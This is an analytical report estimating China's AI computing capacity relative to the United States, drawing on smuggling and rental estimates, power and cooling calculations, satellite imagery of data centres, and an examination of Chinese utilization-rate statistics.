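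Epoch AI estimated the flow in two ways, from the export side and from the Chinese side. On the export side, it collected allegations from indictments and news reports about chips that had gone missing or been sent on to China. The alleged total was about 282,000 H100e, nearly 90 per cent of it from two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for possible exaggeration, then scaled it up to 530,000 H100e by assuming that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light. It based that rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for sales that bypass dealers, which gave 700,000 H100e.

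Blending the two produced a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If that median is right, smugglers brought in more Nvidia compute than the 400,000 H100e that Epoch AI attributes to Nvidia's official sales in China since 2022. Using the median in place of ChinaTalk's figure would raise China's total to just over 3 million H100e.

Epoch AI's median is 47 per cent above ChinaTalk's in H100e but only 23 per cent above it in number of chips (466,000 against 378,000). Much of the gap in H100e arises because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, which counts for about 2.5 H100e. The two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took its dealer numbers for that year and much of its resale method from the same source. Their rough agreement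 is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

As a separate check, Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. False declarations by smugglers would explain the gap, although customs records often disagree for innocent reasons too. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, equates an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

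### Compute rented abroad

Rentals are the largest part of ChinaTalk's total and the part it trusts least. ChinaTalk listed known projects, such as a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor involving ByteDance and Oracle, and gave each a range based on tender documents and press reports. It then multiplied the sum by a factor to allow for unreported deals. It also asked the four main American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, but none would say.

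King (2026) argues in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be raising China's compute by more than 60 per cent. Rentals at ChinaTalk's central figure would add about 56 per cent to the compute on Chinese soil.

Individual contracts show that the business is large. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e) from a Japanese cloud provider. It also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity under five- to seven-year contracts. US law currently allows these rentals.

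A developer's distance from these data centres hardly affects a training run. Delays matter a great deal between chips that are working on the same model, but those chips can all be in one building in Johor. ChinaTalk's argument is therefore weak when it suggests that signal delays over the long distance probably rule out large-scale training. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. Engineers can even carry the data in by hand. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home.

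### The American share

Epoch AI has counted American compute from company accounts, customs records and individual data centres. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports, from sales-based data, that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google's own TPU chips alone are equivalent to almost 4 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk's central estimate for all of China. xAI and CoreWeave together held roughly another 1.4 million H100e, bringing the seven American companies' share to about 78 per cent of the world total.

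In October 2026, Epoch AI published a second count, based on customs records and estimates of domestic production. Taiwanese factories package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch could use trade records to trace the chips from there. By this method, 72 per cent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, so the average chip there has about half the peak speed of the average chip elsewhere.

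Surveys of individual machines capture less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* recorded 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union in March 2025, but covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, caution that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. The American lead of nearly eight to one could therefore be too large. If the survey covered a fifth of American compute and a tenth of China's, the true ratio would be just under four to one. The customs records, which don't depend on finding the buildings, give a ratio of about seven to one.

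More recent surveys show a similar pattern. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI had identified more than 60 very large AI data centres by July 2026, only three of them in China. The full list represented about 12 million H100e, though it included sites still under construction. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

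### Territory, owner and user

Customs records assign a chip to the country where it ends up, while company accounts assign it to its owner. Neither identifies the user. For most American chips all three are in the United States, but elsewhere they often differ:

| Chips | Territory | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas | United States | United States (Oracle) | United States (OpenAI) |
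| Oracle cluster in Johor | Malaysia | United States | China (ByteDance) |
| Megaspeed's data centres | Malaysia | Singapore | Its cloud customers |
| American cloud site in Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | United States | Customers in any country |

Malaysia's rank depends heavily on whether chips are counted by territory or by owner. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia located the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. If four-fifths of the located chips are B200s, as Epoch AI assumes for the missing ones, they equal around 190,000 H100e. A list by territory would credit all of them to Malaysia, adding nearly four times the compute that the 2025 survey recorded in the whole European Union, while a list by owner would credit Malaysia with none. The owner is also uncertain, since C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's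 ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The 50,000 missing chips are hard to classify in any total that combines smuggling with rentals. They count as smuggled if smugglers took them to China, but as rentals if they are running in an unrecorded data centre in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers. An analyst who takes the smuggling figure from indictments and the rental figure from estimates of regional capacity could count them twice.

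American policy once gave the Gulf states a reason to prefer that American companies own the chips in their data centres. An export rule of January 2025 limited Saudi Arabia and many other countries to importing advanced chips equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that they could get around the cap by working with American cloud companies that the US government had vetted. The same Saudi data centre, serving the same customers, could therefore count towards the Saudi limit or not, depending on who owned its chips. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025.

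China's share also changes with the method. The 1.8 million H100e on its territory are about 9 per cent of the world total of 20 million that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch AI. This share is close to the customs-based estimate of 10 per cent. Adding the compute that Chinese companies rent raises it to 14 per cent. Counting by user also subtracts whatever they rent from American owners from the American total.

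The differences are even larger for companies. OpenAI owns virtually none of the chips it runs on, yet Epoch AI estimates that it was using 1.74 million H100e (range 1.25 to 2.19 million) at the end of 2025. That is about the same as ChinaTalk's count for the whole Chinese mainland. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites a similar comparison between OpenAI and the entire Chinese AI industry.

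None of the three attributions shows that a country controls the chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes activities linked to companies headquartered in a country from those on its soil, and notes that neither connection alone gives a government control. Malaysia could cut the power to a data centre in Johor, and the United States could order Oracle to stop serving ByteDance, but neither could make the cluster work for its own developers without the other's cooperation.

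### The H20 and the limits of the H100-equivalent

All of these totals use peak arithmetic speed, which is a less accurate measure for the H20 than for any other chip in the Chinese count. Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed to satisfy American export rules but gave it fast memory. The H20 is rated at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100, but it can read 4.0 terabytes per second from memory, more than the H100's 3.35.

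Memory speed matters because a language model writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each new token the chip has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set, and it can share one reading among several requests. With N parameters of one byte each and b requests at once, one step takes approximately:

> time = the larger of (2 × N × b ÷ peak speed) and (N ÷ memory speed)

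When a model with 70 billion parameters handles ten requests at once, the H20 needs about 5 milliseconds per step for the arithmetic and 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters. The two overlap, so the step takes 17.5 milliseconds. The H100 finishes the arithmetic in under a millisecond but needs 21 milliseconds to read the parameters. The H20 is therefore 19 per cent faster, although it counts as only 0.15 H100e.

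The H20's advantage disappears as the number of requests handled at once rises. At about 44 the two chips are equally fast, and at 200 the H100 is more than four times as fast because the H20's slower arithmetic limits it. The formula leaves out the stored context of each conversation, which the chip also has to read at every step, so long conversations favour the H20. Training favours the H100, and so does reading a user's prompt, because a chip can process many tokens of the prompt at once.

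The 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk counts in China are worth 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and 1.8 million by memory speed, an eightfold difference. The choice of measure matters little for the B200, which is widely used in recent American data centres, because it has about 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed and 2.4 times its memory speed. A ranking by H100e therefore understates China's capacity to answer users' requests relative to that of the United States.

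Memory speed alone would not be a fair measure either, because large models run on many chips at once and depend on the links between them. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for both memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applies the index to chip sales. It finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the newest systems account for the difference, the H20's advantage is temporary, and a country that bought most of its Nvidia chips before mid-2025 is losing ground in inference faster than its H100e total indicates.

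## Electricity and power capacity as a measure

Every running chip draws electricity, regardless of who sold it or how it entered the country. Analysts can use power to estimate a country's compute without sales records, or to check whether the country has enough power to run the chips in those records. But the electricity figures in comparisons of the United States and China often measure different things.

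### Generation, consumption, plans and chips

Gigawatts (GW) measure how fast a site can use electricity, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure how much it uses. A site that draws one gigawatt for a whole year uses 8.76 TWh.

The broadest measure is national generation, the electricity a country produces for all purposes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used it when he said that China has twice as much energy as the United States (quoted in Bloomberg's *China's AI advantage*). AI needs only a small share of either country's electricity. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads. According to its *What you need to know about AI data centers*, that is about 5 per cent of average American generation and 2.5 per cent of China's.

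Data-centre electricity use is narrower, but it includes websites, video, banking and storage as well as AI.

Planned capacity may include sites that do not exist yet. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* forecasts this kind of capacity. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of roughly 1 GW that could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028 and adds nothing to China's compute until then.

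The power that AI chips draw is the most relevant quantity, although it also depends on what the analyst includes. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips required "over 10 gigawatts". Epoch AI estimates 30 GW for much the same hardware, after multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. The chips alone therefore account for 12 GW, so The Decoder's figure probably leaves out most of the overhead.

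### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

The conversion from power to compute takes two divisions:

> H100e = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ watts per H100e

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power used by its servers, network switches and other computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data-centre dataset, assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators. Annual averages are lower because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, and an analyst who applied that figure instead of 1.2 to a Google site's peak capacity would overestimate the number of chips there by about 10 per cent.

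The figure for watts per H100e must include the power used by other equipment as well as the chip. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, which gives about 1,270 watts, and then adds 14 per cent for equipment outside the servers, for a total of about 1,450. A 100-megawatt facility with a PUE of 1.3 can therefore run about 53,000 H100s. Dividing 100 megawatts by 700 watts would overstate the number as 143,000, because it leaves out this other equipment and the facility's overhead.

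Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile of xAI's data centre in Memphis, cites a stock-market filing by SpaceX, xAI's owner, that lists 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean power for the servers. With the extra 14 per cent, each processor needs about 2.2 kilowatts. Each counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the site needs less than 0.9 kilowatts per H100e.

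The same calculation is possible for other sites that Epoch AI has profiled, in *Colossus 1* (2026), *Google Omaha* (2026), *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026):

| Site | Chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska | Google TPUs | 237 | 199,000 | 1.19 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 1.23 |
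| VNET Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 | 123,000 | 1.80 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend 910C, 910B | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

Colossus 2 has 5.6 times as much IT power as Horinger but nearly 14 times as much compute. The two Ascend sites need 2.1 to 2.5 times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2. These ratios partly reflect Epoch AI's assumptions, because at most sites it infers the chips from the power. The two Ascend sites differ by 17 per cent in power per H100e, even though nearly all their chips are the same model.

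Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 linked Ascend processors, delivers roughly 0.3 EFLOPS and draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable GB200 system. A rack of 72 GB200 processors has a 16-bit peak of about 0.18 EFLOPS. Huawei's system therefore uses about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. This separate estimate is within the range from the site data.

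Any fixed factor for converting power to compute soon goes out of date. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. Power would rise by two-thirds, while compute would rise 4.5-fold. An analyst who knew the future power but used today's factor would expect only 332,000 H100e.

### How much of China's data-centre electricity goes to AI

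The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an article on China's data-centre policy, says that data centres use 1.68 per cent of the country's electricity. If 30 GW is 2.5 per cent of Chinese generation, the total is about 1,200 GW on average, or 10,500 TWh a year, and the data centres' part comes to:

> 10,500 TWh × 1.68% = 176 TWh a year

The Strategist does not give a year for the percentage, and Columbia Business School warns that there is too little data to estimate this consumption accurately. Feng and Zhao, analysts at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, expect demand to grow by about 17 per cent a year to 479 TWh in 2030. That growth rate implies about 220 TWh in 2025 and 255 TWh in 2026.

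The power demand of AI chips in China can be estimated from ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in the country. The H20 has to be counted separately because it draws a lot of power for its computing speed. It is rated at 400 watts, or about 830 with overheads, but counts for only 0.15 H100e, so it needs 5.5 kilowatts per H100e. China's 1.5 million H20s would draw about 1.2 GW at full load. Domestic chips, at 2 kilowatts per H100e, would draw 1.8 GW, and the remaining imported and smuggled chips would draw about 1 GW if they resemble the H100. The total is about 4 GW, an average of 2.2 kilowatts per H100e.

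For a round 2 million H100e, with a PUE of 1.3, the sum is:

> 2,000,000 × 2.2 kW = 4.4 GW of IT power
>
> 4.4 GW × 1.3 = 5.7 GW of facility power
>
> 5.7 GW × 70% × 8,760 hours = 35 TWh a year

The 70 per cent is the middle of Epoch AI's range for average consumption as a share of capacity at large AI data centres, most of them American. AI would then account for 20 per cent of the 176 TWh, or 14 per cent of the Wood Mackenzie figure for 2026. If Chinese chips are idle more often than American ones, as reports of empty data centres in western China suggest, AI's share is smaller.

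Total data-centre electricity is therefore a poor proxy for AI compute. Converting all 176 TWh with the same factors would give China 10 million H100e, five times the number used in the calculation. Changes in the total would not help much either, because doubling AI's electricity use would raise the total by 14 to 20 per cent, which is close to a normal year's growth.

### Reading cooling equipment from space

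The power capacity of an individual AI site is more informative, and analysts can often estimate it from satellite images. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that most operators put large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans in these images, then uses the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat they can remove. It divides that figure by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies to get the IT power.

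Epoch AI's model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity from seven cooling towers at one building in Omaha, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model can't be used for Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans.

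Evidence about cooling can contradict a company's announcement, as it did with Colossus 2. In January 2026 Elon Musk presented the site as the first gigawatt AI data centre, with 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. On 19 January Epoch AI put the site's cooling capacity at about 350 megawatts, too little to run that many chips at full power even in winter, according to Tom's Hardware. At 2.2 kilowatts per chip, 350 megawatts is enough for at most 160,000 chips, or 29 per cent of the number Musk gave.

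Epoch AI's later timeline gives a still lower figure of 239 megawatts of IT power for the site in January. That corresponds to the 110,000 GB200s in SpaceX's filing, a fifth of the number announced. IT power rose to 490 megawatts in April and 946 megawatts in June. Including cooling, the site probably passed 1 gigawatt between April and June. That fits the May date Epoch AI forecast in January, but is later than the February date it forecast in November 2025.

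The filing also supports the method. In September 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers in images of Colossus 2 and estimated 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX later disclosed the same number of chips and 210 megawatts. Cooling limits how many chips can run, regardless of how many the owner has bought, so the images could not show whether the other 440,000 chips were in storage or had never arrived.

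In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used images of the campus to help establish which buildings were likely to contain AI chips and when those buildings began operating. They found nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones, but those in the northern zone had far fewer cooling towers and probably hold ordinary servers. Elsewhere on the campus, they saw water vapour above a tower and coloured ghosting around fans, a sign that the blades were turning. Sales records do not contain this information, and cooling equipment is visible whether the chips inside are legal or smuggled.

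Cooling capacity can overstate the number of chips. Four buildings at Horinger have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power, but Epoch AI reduced its estimate to 216 megawatts because only about 76 per cent of the racks in the surrounding district were reportedly occupied. The images also do not show which chips are installed. The 170 megawatts in use at Horinger support 81,000 H100e if the chips are Ascends, but would support about 200,000 if they were Nvidia's B200s.

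### The powered share

A country can run only as many chips as it has electricity and cooling for:

> powered compute = the smaller of (H100e owned) and (available facility power ÷ PUE ÷ watts per H100e)

The powered share is this quantity divided by the H100e owned. Even without a power shortage it is below one, because of the lag between sale and deployment, which Epoch AI puts at one quarter and Cottier and Bye at four months for Huawei. If a country's stock grows by a factor of g each year and chips start running L years after sale, then:

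> powered share = 1 ÷ g^L

If a country's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent pace of world sales, the powered share is 0.80 with a three-month lag and 0.74 with a four-month lag. Adding a six-month wait for a grid connection to the three-month lag reduces the share to 0.50. If the country stops buying chips, the share approaches one even if grid connections are slow. A low powered share may therefore reflect rapid growth as well as a lack of power.

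American companies face long waits to bring data centres online. The Daily Star cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 44 GW short of power between 2025 and 2028, and reports that generation projects waiting for a grid connection total nearly twice the country's installed capacity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that an American data centre takes about 24 months to get from approval to running chips, compared with 22 in the United Arab Emirates.

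In one financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million over its lifetime, while doubling its electricity price costs $441 million. Companies therefore have reason to pay extra for power that arrives sooner. For its Colossus 2 data center, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a late grid connection may simply postpone their delivery rather than leave them in warehouses. In that case, the power shortage slows the growth of installed compute but barely changes the share that is powered. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect more chips to wait in storage if operators commit to fixed delivery schedules. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a late 2025 podcast interview that the company already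 had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. He gave no number, so his remark cannot be turned into a national share. Musk predicted in January 2026 that the industry would soon make "more chips than we can turn on", except in China.

### Does cheap electricity make up for weaker chips?

Musk makes an exception for China because of how fast it builds power stations. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026) reports that China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025 and will add more than 3,400 GW over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States. On this view, China can use chips that waste electricity because it has plenty of it. Howard Yu of the business school IMD told Al Jazeera, in *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?*, that advancing AI is now an "electricity problem as much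 as a chip problem".

Electricity prices lend the argument some support. The Strategist reports that small solar projects in western China can sell power for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in some eastern regions. At those prices, an Ascend site in the west would pay about as much for electricity per H100e as one in the east with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, because the Ascend chips use a little over twice as much electricity for the same capacity but each kilowatt-hour costs less than half as much.

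According to The Strategist, China also began to introduce electricity subsidies of up to 50 per cent in November 2025 for data centres that use domestic chips, after restrictions stopped its large technology companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced products. With the full discount, such a site would pay 5 to 25 per cent more for power per H100e than a Blackwell site paying the normal price, instead of more than twice as much. The higher power consumption of domestic chips is enough to explain the subsidies, though The Strategist also reads them as evidence of weak demand for data centres.

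However, the saving is small compared with the cost of the whole data centre. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the electricity price reduces the value of an American site by only about 4 per cent. A site whose chips use twice as much electricity would lose a similar amount on energy, and would also have to pay for extra power and cooling equipment. Cheap power can recover most of that loss, but the site still needs the chips.

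Matching one Nvidia B200 takes about 3.3 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, which China has difficulty making in large numbers. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged next to an AI processor. SemiAnalysis calculates that Chinese factories could make enough of the processors themselves, even tens of millions a year if they gave all their advanced capacity to Ascend. But Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable HBM at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. By 2028 the gap in performance per chip will have become more important, and extra electricity cannot close either gap.

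The location of China's data centres further weakens the electricity argument. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Al Jazeera that the big eastern cities, where most Chinese data centres are, have power supply difficulties and restrict new construction. Beijing wants to move computing towards regions with surplus power. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, finds that the new five-year energy plan treats computing as a source of demand for wind and solar power that would otherwise go to waste. Ma also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American technology companies outspend the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. The gap would probably be much smaller if electricity were the scarce input.

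A proposal to sell Nvidia's H200 to China illustrates how little of the country's new generating capacity a large stock of AI chips would use. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Chinese factories could not match the computing power of three million H200s before 2028 or 2029. The H200 has the same rated power as the H100, so running all three million would take about 5.7 GW including overheads, or about 1 per cent of the generating capacity that China added in 2025.

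## How much installed compute stands idle

A chip with power and cooling can still sit idle. The occupied share accounts for this by measuring the fraction of powered chip-time assigned to a job, but few real figures for it exist. Chinese officials, companies and journalists publish many "utilization rates", from under 5 per cent to 71.4 per cent, but most measure something other than the occupied share.

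### Four kinds of utilization rate

Suppose a data centre has room for 10,000 chips. Its owner has installed and powered 7,000 and rented out 5,000 of those. At a typical moment 3,500 chips are assigned to a job, and their processors are active 60 per cent of the time. The owner could publish any of these figures as the centre's utilization rate:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racking rate | 7,000 installed ÷ 10,000 places | 70% |
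| Rental rate | 5,000 rented ÷ 7,000 installed | 71% |
| Occupied share | 3,500 assigned to a job ÷ 7,000 installed | 50% |
| Processor activity | 3,500 × 60% ÷ 7,000 installed | 30% |

The rental rate overstates the share of chips occupied by jobs, because customers sometimes pay for chips and leave them idle. Processor activity understates that share, because a chip waiting for data in the middle of a job is still occupied. The racking rate does not measure how many chips are idle, because an empty rack contains no chips.

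Chinese statistics mostly use the racking rate (上架率). A glossary on the Beijing city government's website defines data-centre utilization, or "racking rate", as the number of racks in actual use divided by the total. The national survey of April 2025 took the same approach. The Shanghai commission's notice lists the equipment racking rate but no measure of how much the chips ran. A centre full of servers could therefore have a racking rate of 100 per cent even if it had no customers.

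MIIT's figure of 71.4 per cent for June 2026 is also a racking rate, although Xinhua's English report and People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) call it a "utilization rate". Xinhua's Chinese report, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026), applies it to all the country's computing facilities.

Most of China's data center racks hold ordinary servers. China had 14.45 million standard racks in March 2026, according to *警惕算力泡沫* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they could supply 36 GW, including about 26 GW for the racks that are filled. China's AI chips need roughly 4.4 GW, about a sixth of the power for filled racks. The racking rate, or share of racks filled, is useful for estimating how many chips a building holds, as Epoch AI did at Horinger, but it is not a reason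 to reduce a count of chips already made.

The same confusion affects Beijing's targets. *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), an action plan for greener data centres, called for a national racking rate of at least 60 per cent by the end of 2025 and for no new large data centres to be planned in cities with a rate below 50 per cent. The Strategist describes both numbers as utilization rates and contrasts the 60 per cent with reports that some western centres are only 20 to 30 per cent utilized. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* gives the target a third meaning, getting 60 per cent of the country's data centres online.

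### How the building boom left chips without customers

China's boom began in 2022 with Eastern Data, Western Computing, a government programme to build data centres in western regions, where energy is cheap, for customers in the east. Reuters (2025) found in procurement documents that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a commentary first published on the messaging platform WeChat, counts 458 tenders for AI computing projects in 2024. Even counties planned centres, and the commentary mentions one in Dong'e county, Shandong, that was to cost 1.5 billion yuan.

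Local governments had reasons to build regardless of demand. As 赛格大道 explains, their targets cover money invested, racks installed and rated computing speed, whereas a business needs to sell chip-hours. Provinces competed for projects with subsidies, tax benefits and cheap rent. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments tended to build without considering demand because they expected government bodies and state-owned firms to become customers.

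Helen Fang, head of industrial research at HSBC, told the *South China Morning Post* that many of the new government-backed centres standing idle were in the wrong place or too small (Pan, in *Tech war*). CAICT estimates that pre-training a large model requires a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips, while small local centres, with around 100 PFLOPS (0.1 EFLOPS), suit inference and adapting finished models. At FP16, 100 PFLOPS is the combined peak of about 100 H100s.

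Investors had expected to rent chips to companies training models. According to TechSpot's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* investigation, this business had seemed certain to succeed until the Chinese developer DeepSeek became prominent in early 2025. Companies that could adopt DeepSeek's freely available models had less reason to train their own, so demand moved towards inference.

Inference is often more sensitive to distance. Guo (2026) says in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, that signals from some regions take as long as 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai. CAICT puts the acceptable delay at about 50 milliseconds for text conversations and 200 for generating images or video. A remote centre could therefore produce video or process documents overnight, but it would have trouble serving a busy chatbot in Shanghai.

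By early 2025 some owners were trying to sell. Xiao Li, a data-centre project manager, told *MIT Technology Review* that "everyone seems to be selling, but there aren't many buyers". Resale does not change the number of chips in the country, but it can raise the occupied share if the buyer has work for them. Reuters found more than 100 cancelled projects in the eighteen months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. A project cancelled before its chips arrive has no idle hardware, so it should not count as evidence of a low occupied share.

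### What the low figures measure

The most dramatic figure comes from Chinese news outlets, which reported that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) repeats it from *MIT Technology Review*. The figure is a maximum and applies only to new facilities. It is also old, since China's AI computing capacity grew from 788 EFLOPS in June 2025 to 2,592 in September 2026. Even if 80 per cent of everything installed by June 2025 were still idle, that would be 630 EFLOPS, about a quarter of the later total. Newer centres may be idle too, but the 2025 figure is not evidence of that.

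The lowest figure is for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in computers, rather than AI chips. Pan cites a report by China's State Information Centre, a government research body, which found that privately held servers used less than 5 per cent of their CPU capacity. In an AI server, the CPU mainly prepares and directs work for the AI chips, so it can be nearly idle while they are busy.

The range of 20 to 30 per cent is more relevant but poorly defined. Reuters attributes it to four sources, gives no formula and applies it to the data centres built during the boom. The Strategist applies the same range only to some western centres. Neither article supports applying the range to all of China's AI chips, many of which belong to large technology companies that built clusters for their own use.

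*警惕算力泡沫* cites several apparently independent sources for a national rate of about 30 per cent. One is Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, who said at an industry conference in 2026 that average GPU utilization in China's AI computing centres was below 30 per cent. Zhang's figure is the product of two coefficients:

> 0.6 (how fast the chips run) × 0.5 (how fully they are loaded) = 0.30

Only the 0.5 resembles an occupied share. An analyst who used the 30 per cent as that share and then multiplied it by MFU would count the loss from slow running twice. With an MFU of 0.35, the result would be 10.5 per cent of peak instead of 17.5. The 0.6 is hard to interpret. It is unlikely to be an average MFU, because CAICT considers 40 to 50 per cent a good result for a training cluster.

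The figure with the clearest arithmetic comes from CAICT. In 2025, as 赛格大道 reports, China's AI computing centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 per cent. A card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour. This is close to the definition of the occupied share, but the total is far too small to cover the whole country:

> 3.8 billion card-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = 434,000 chips

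CAICT's own report on AI infrastructure cites sales of more than 2.7 million AI accelerators in China in 2024. The 36.8 per cent utilization rate therefore covers a pool equal to only 16 per cent of one year's sales. That pool may consist of the centres that offer capacity to outside customers. Guo and Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) both later omit this limit and present 36.8 per cent as the actual utilization rate of AI computing nationwide.

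CAICT's report gives no national average, but it says that use varies widely and that centres led by local governments or state-owned platforms have the most room for improvement. One such centre, in Ningbo, has reported more than 80 per cent use since it opened in 2023. Another, in Lichuan, a small city in Hubei, passed 80 per cent within three months of offering DeepSeek's models. CAICT chose both as success stories, so they are not evidence of typical use.

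According to Guo, clusters of about 10,000 chips generally have racking rates above 70 per cent but server utilization of only 25 to 40 per cent. Among centres with about 1,000 chips, the best reach 60 to 85 per cent, while most state-owned and western ones reach only 25 to 45 per cent. Guo also finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are generally full, while most of those with lesser-known brands are idle.

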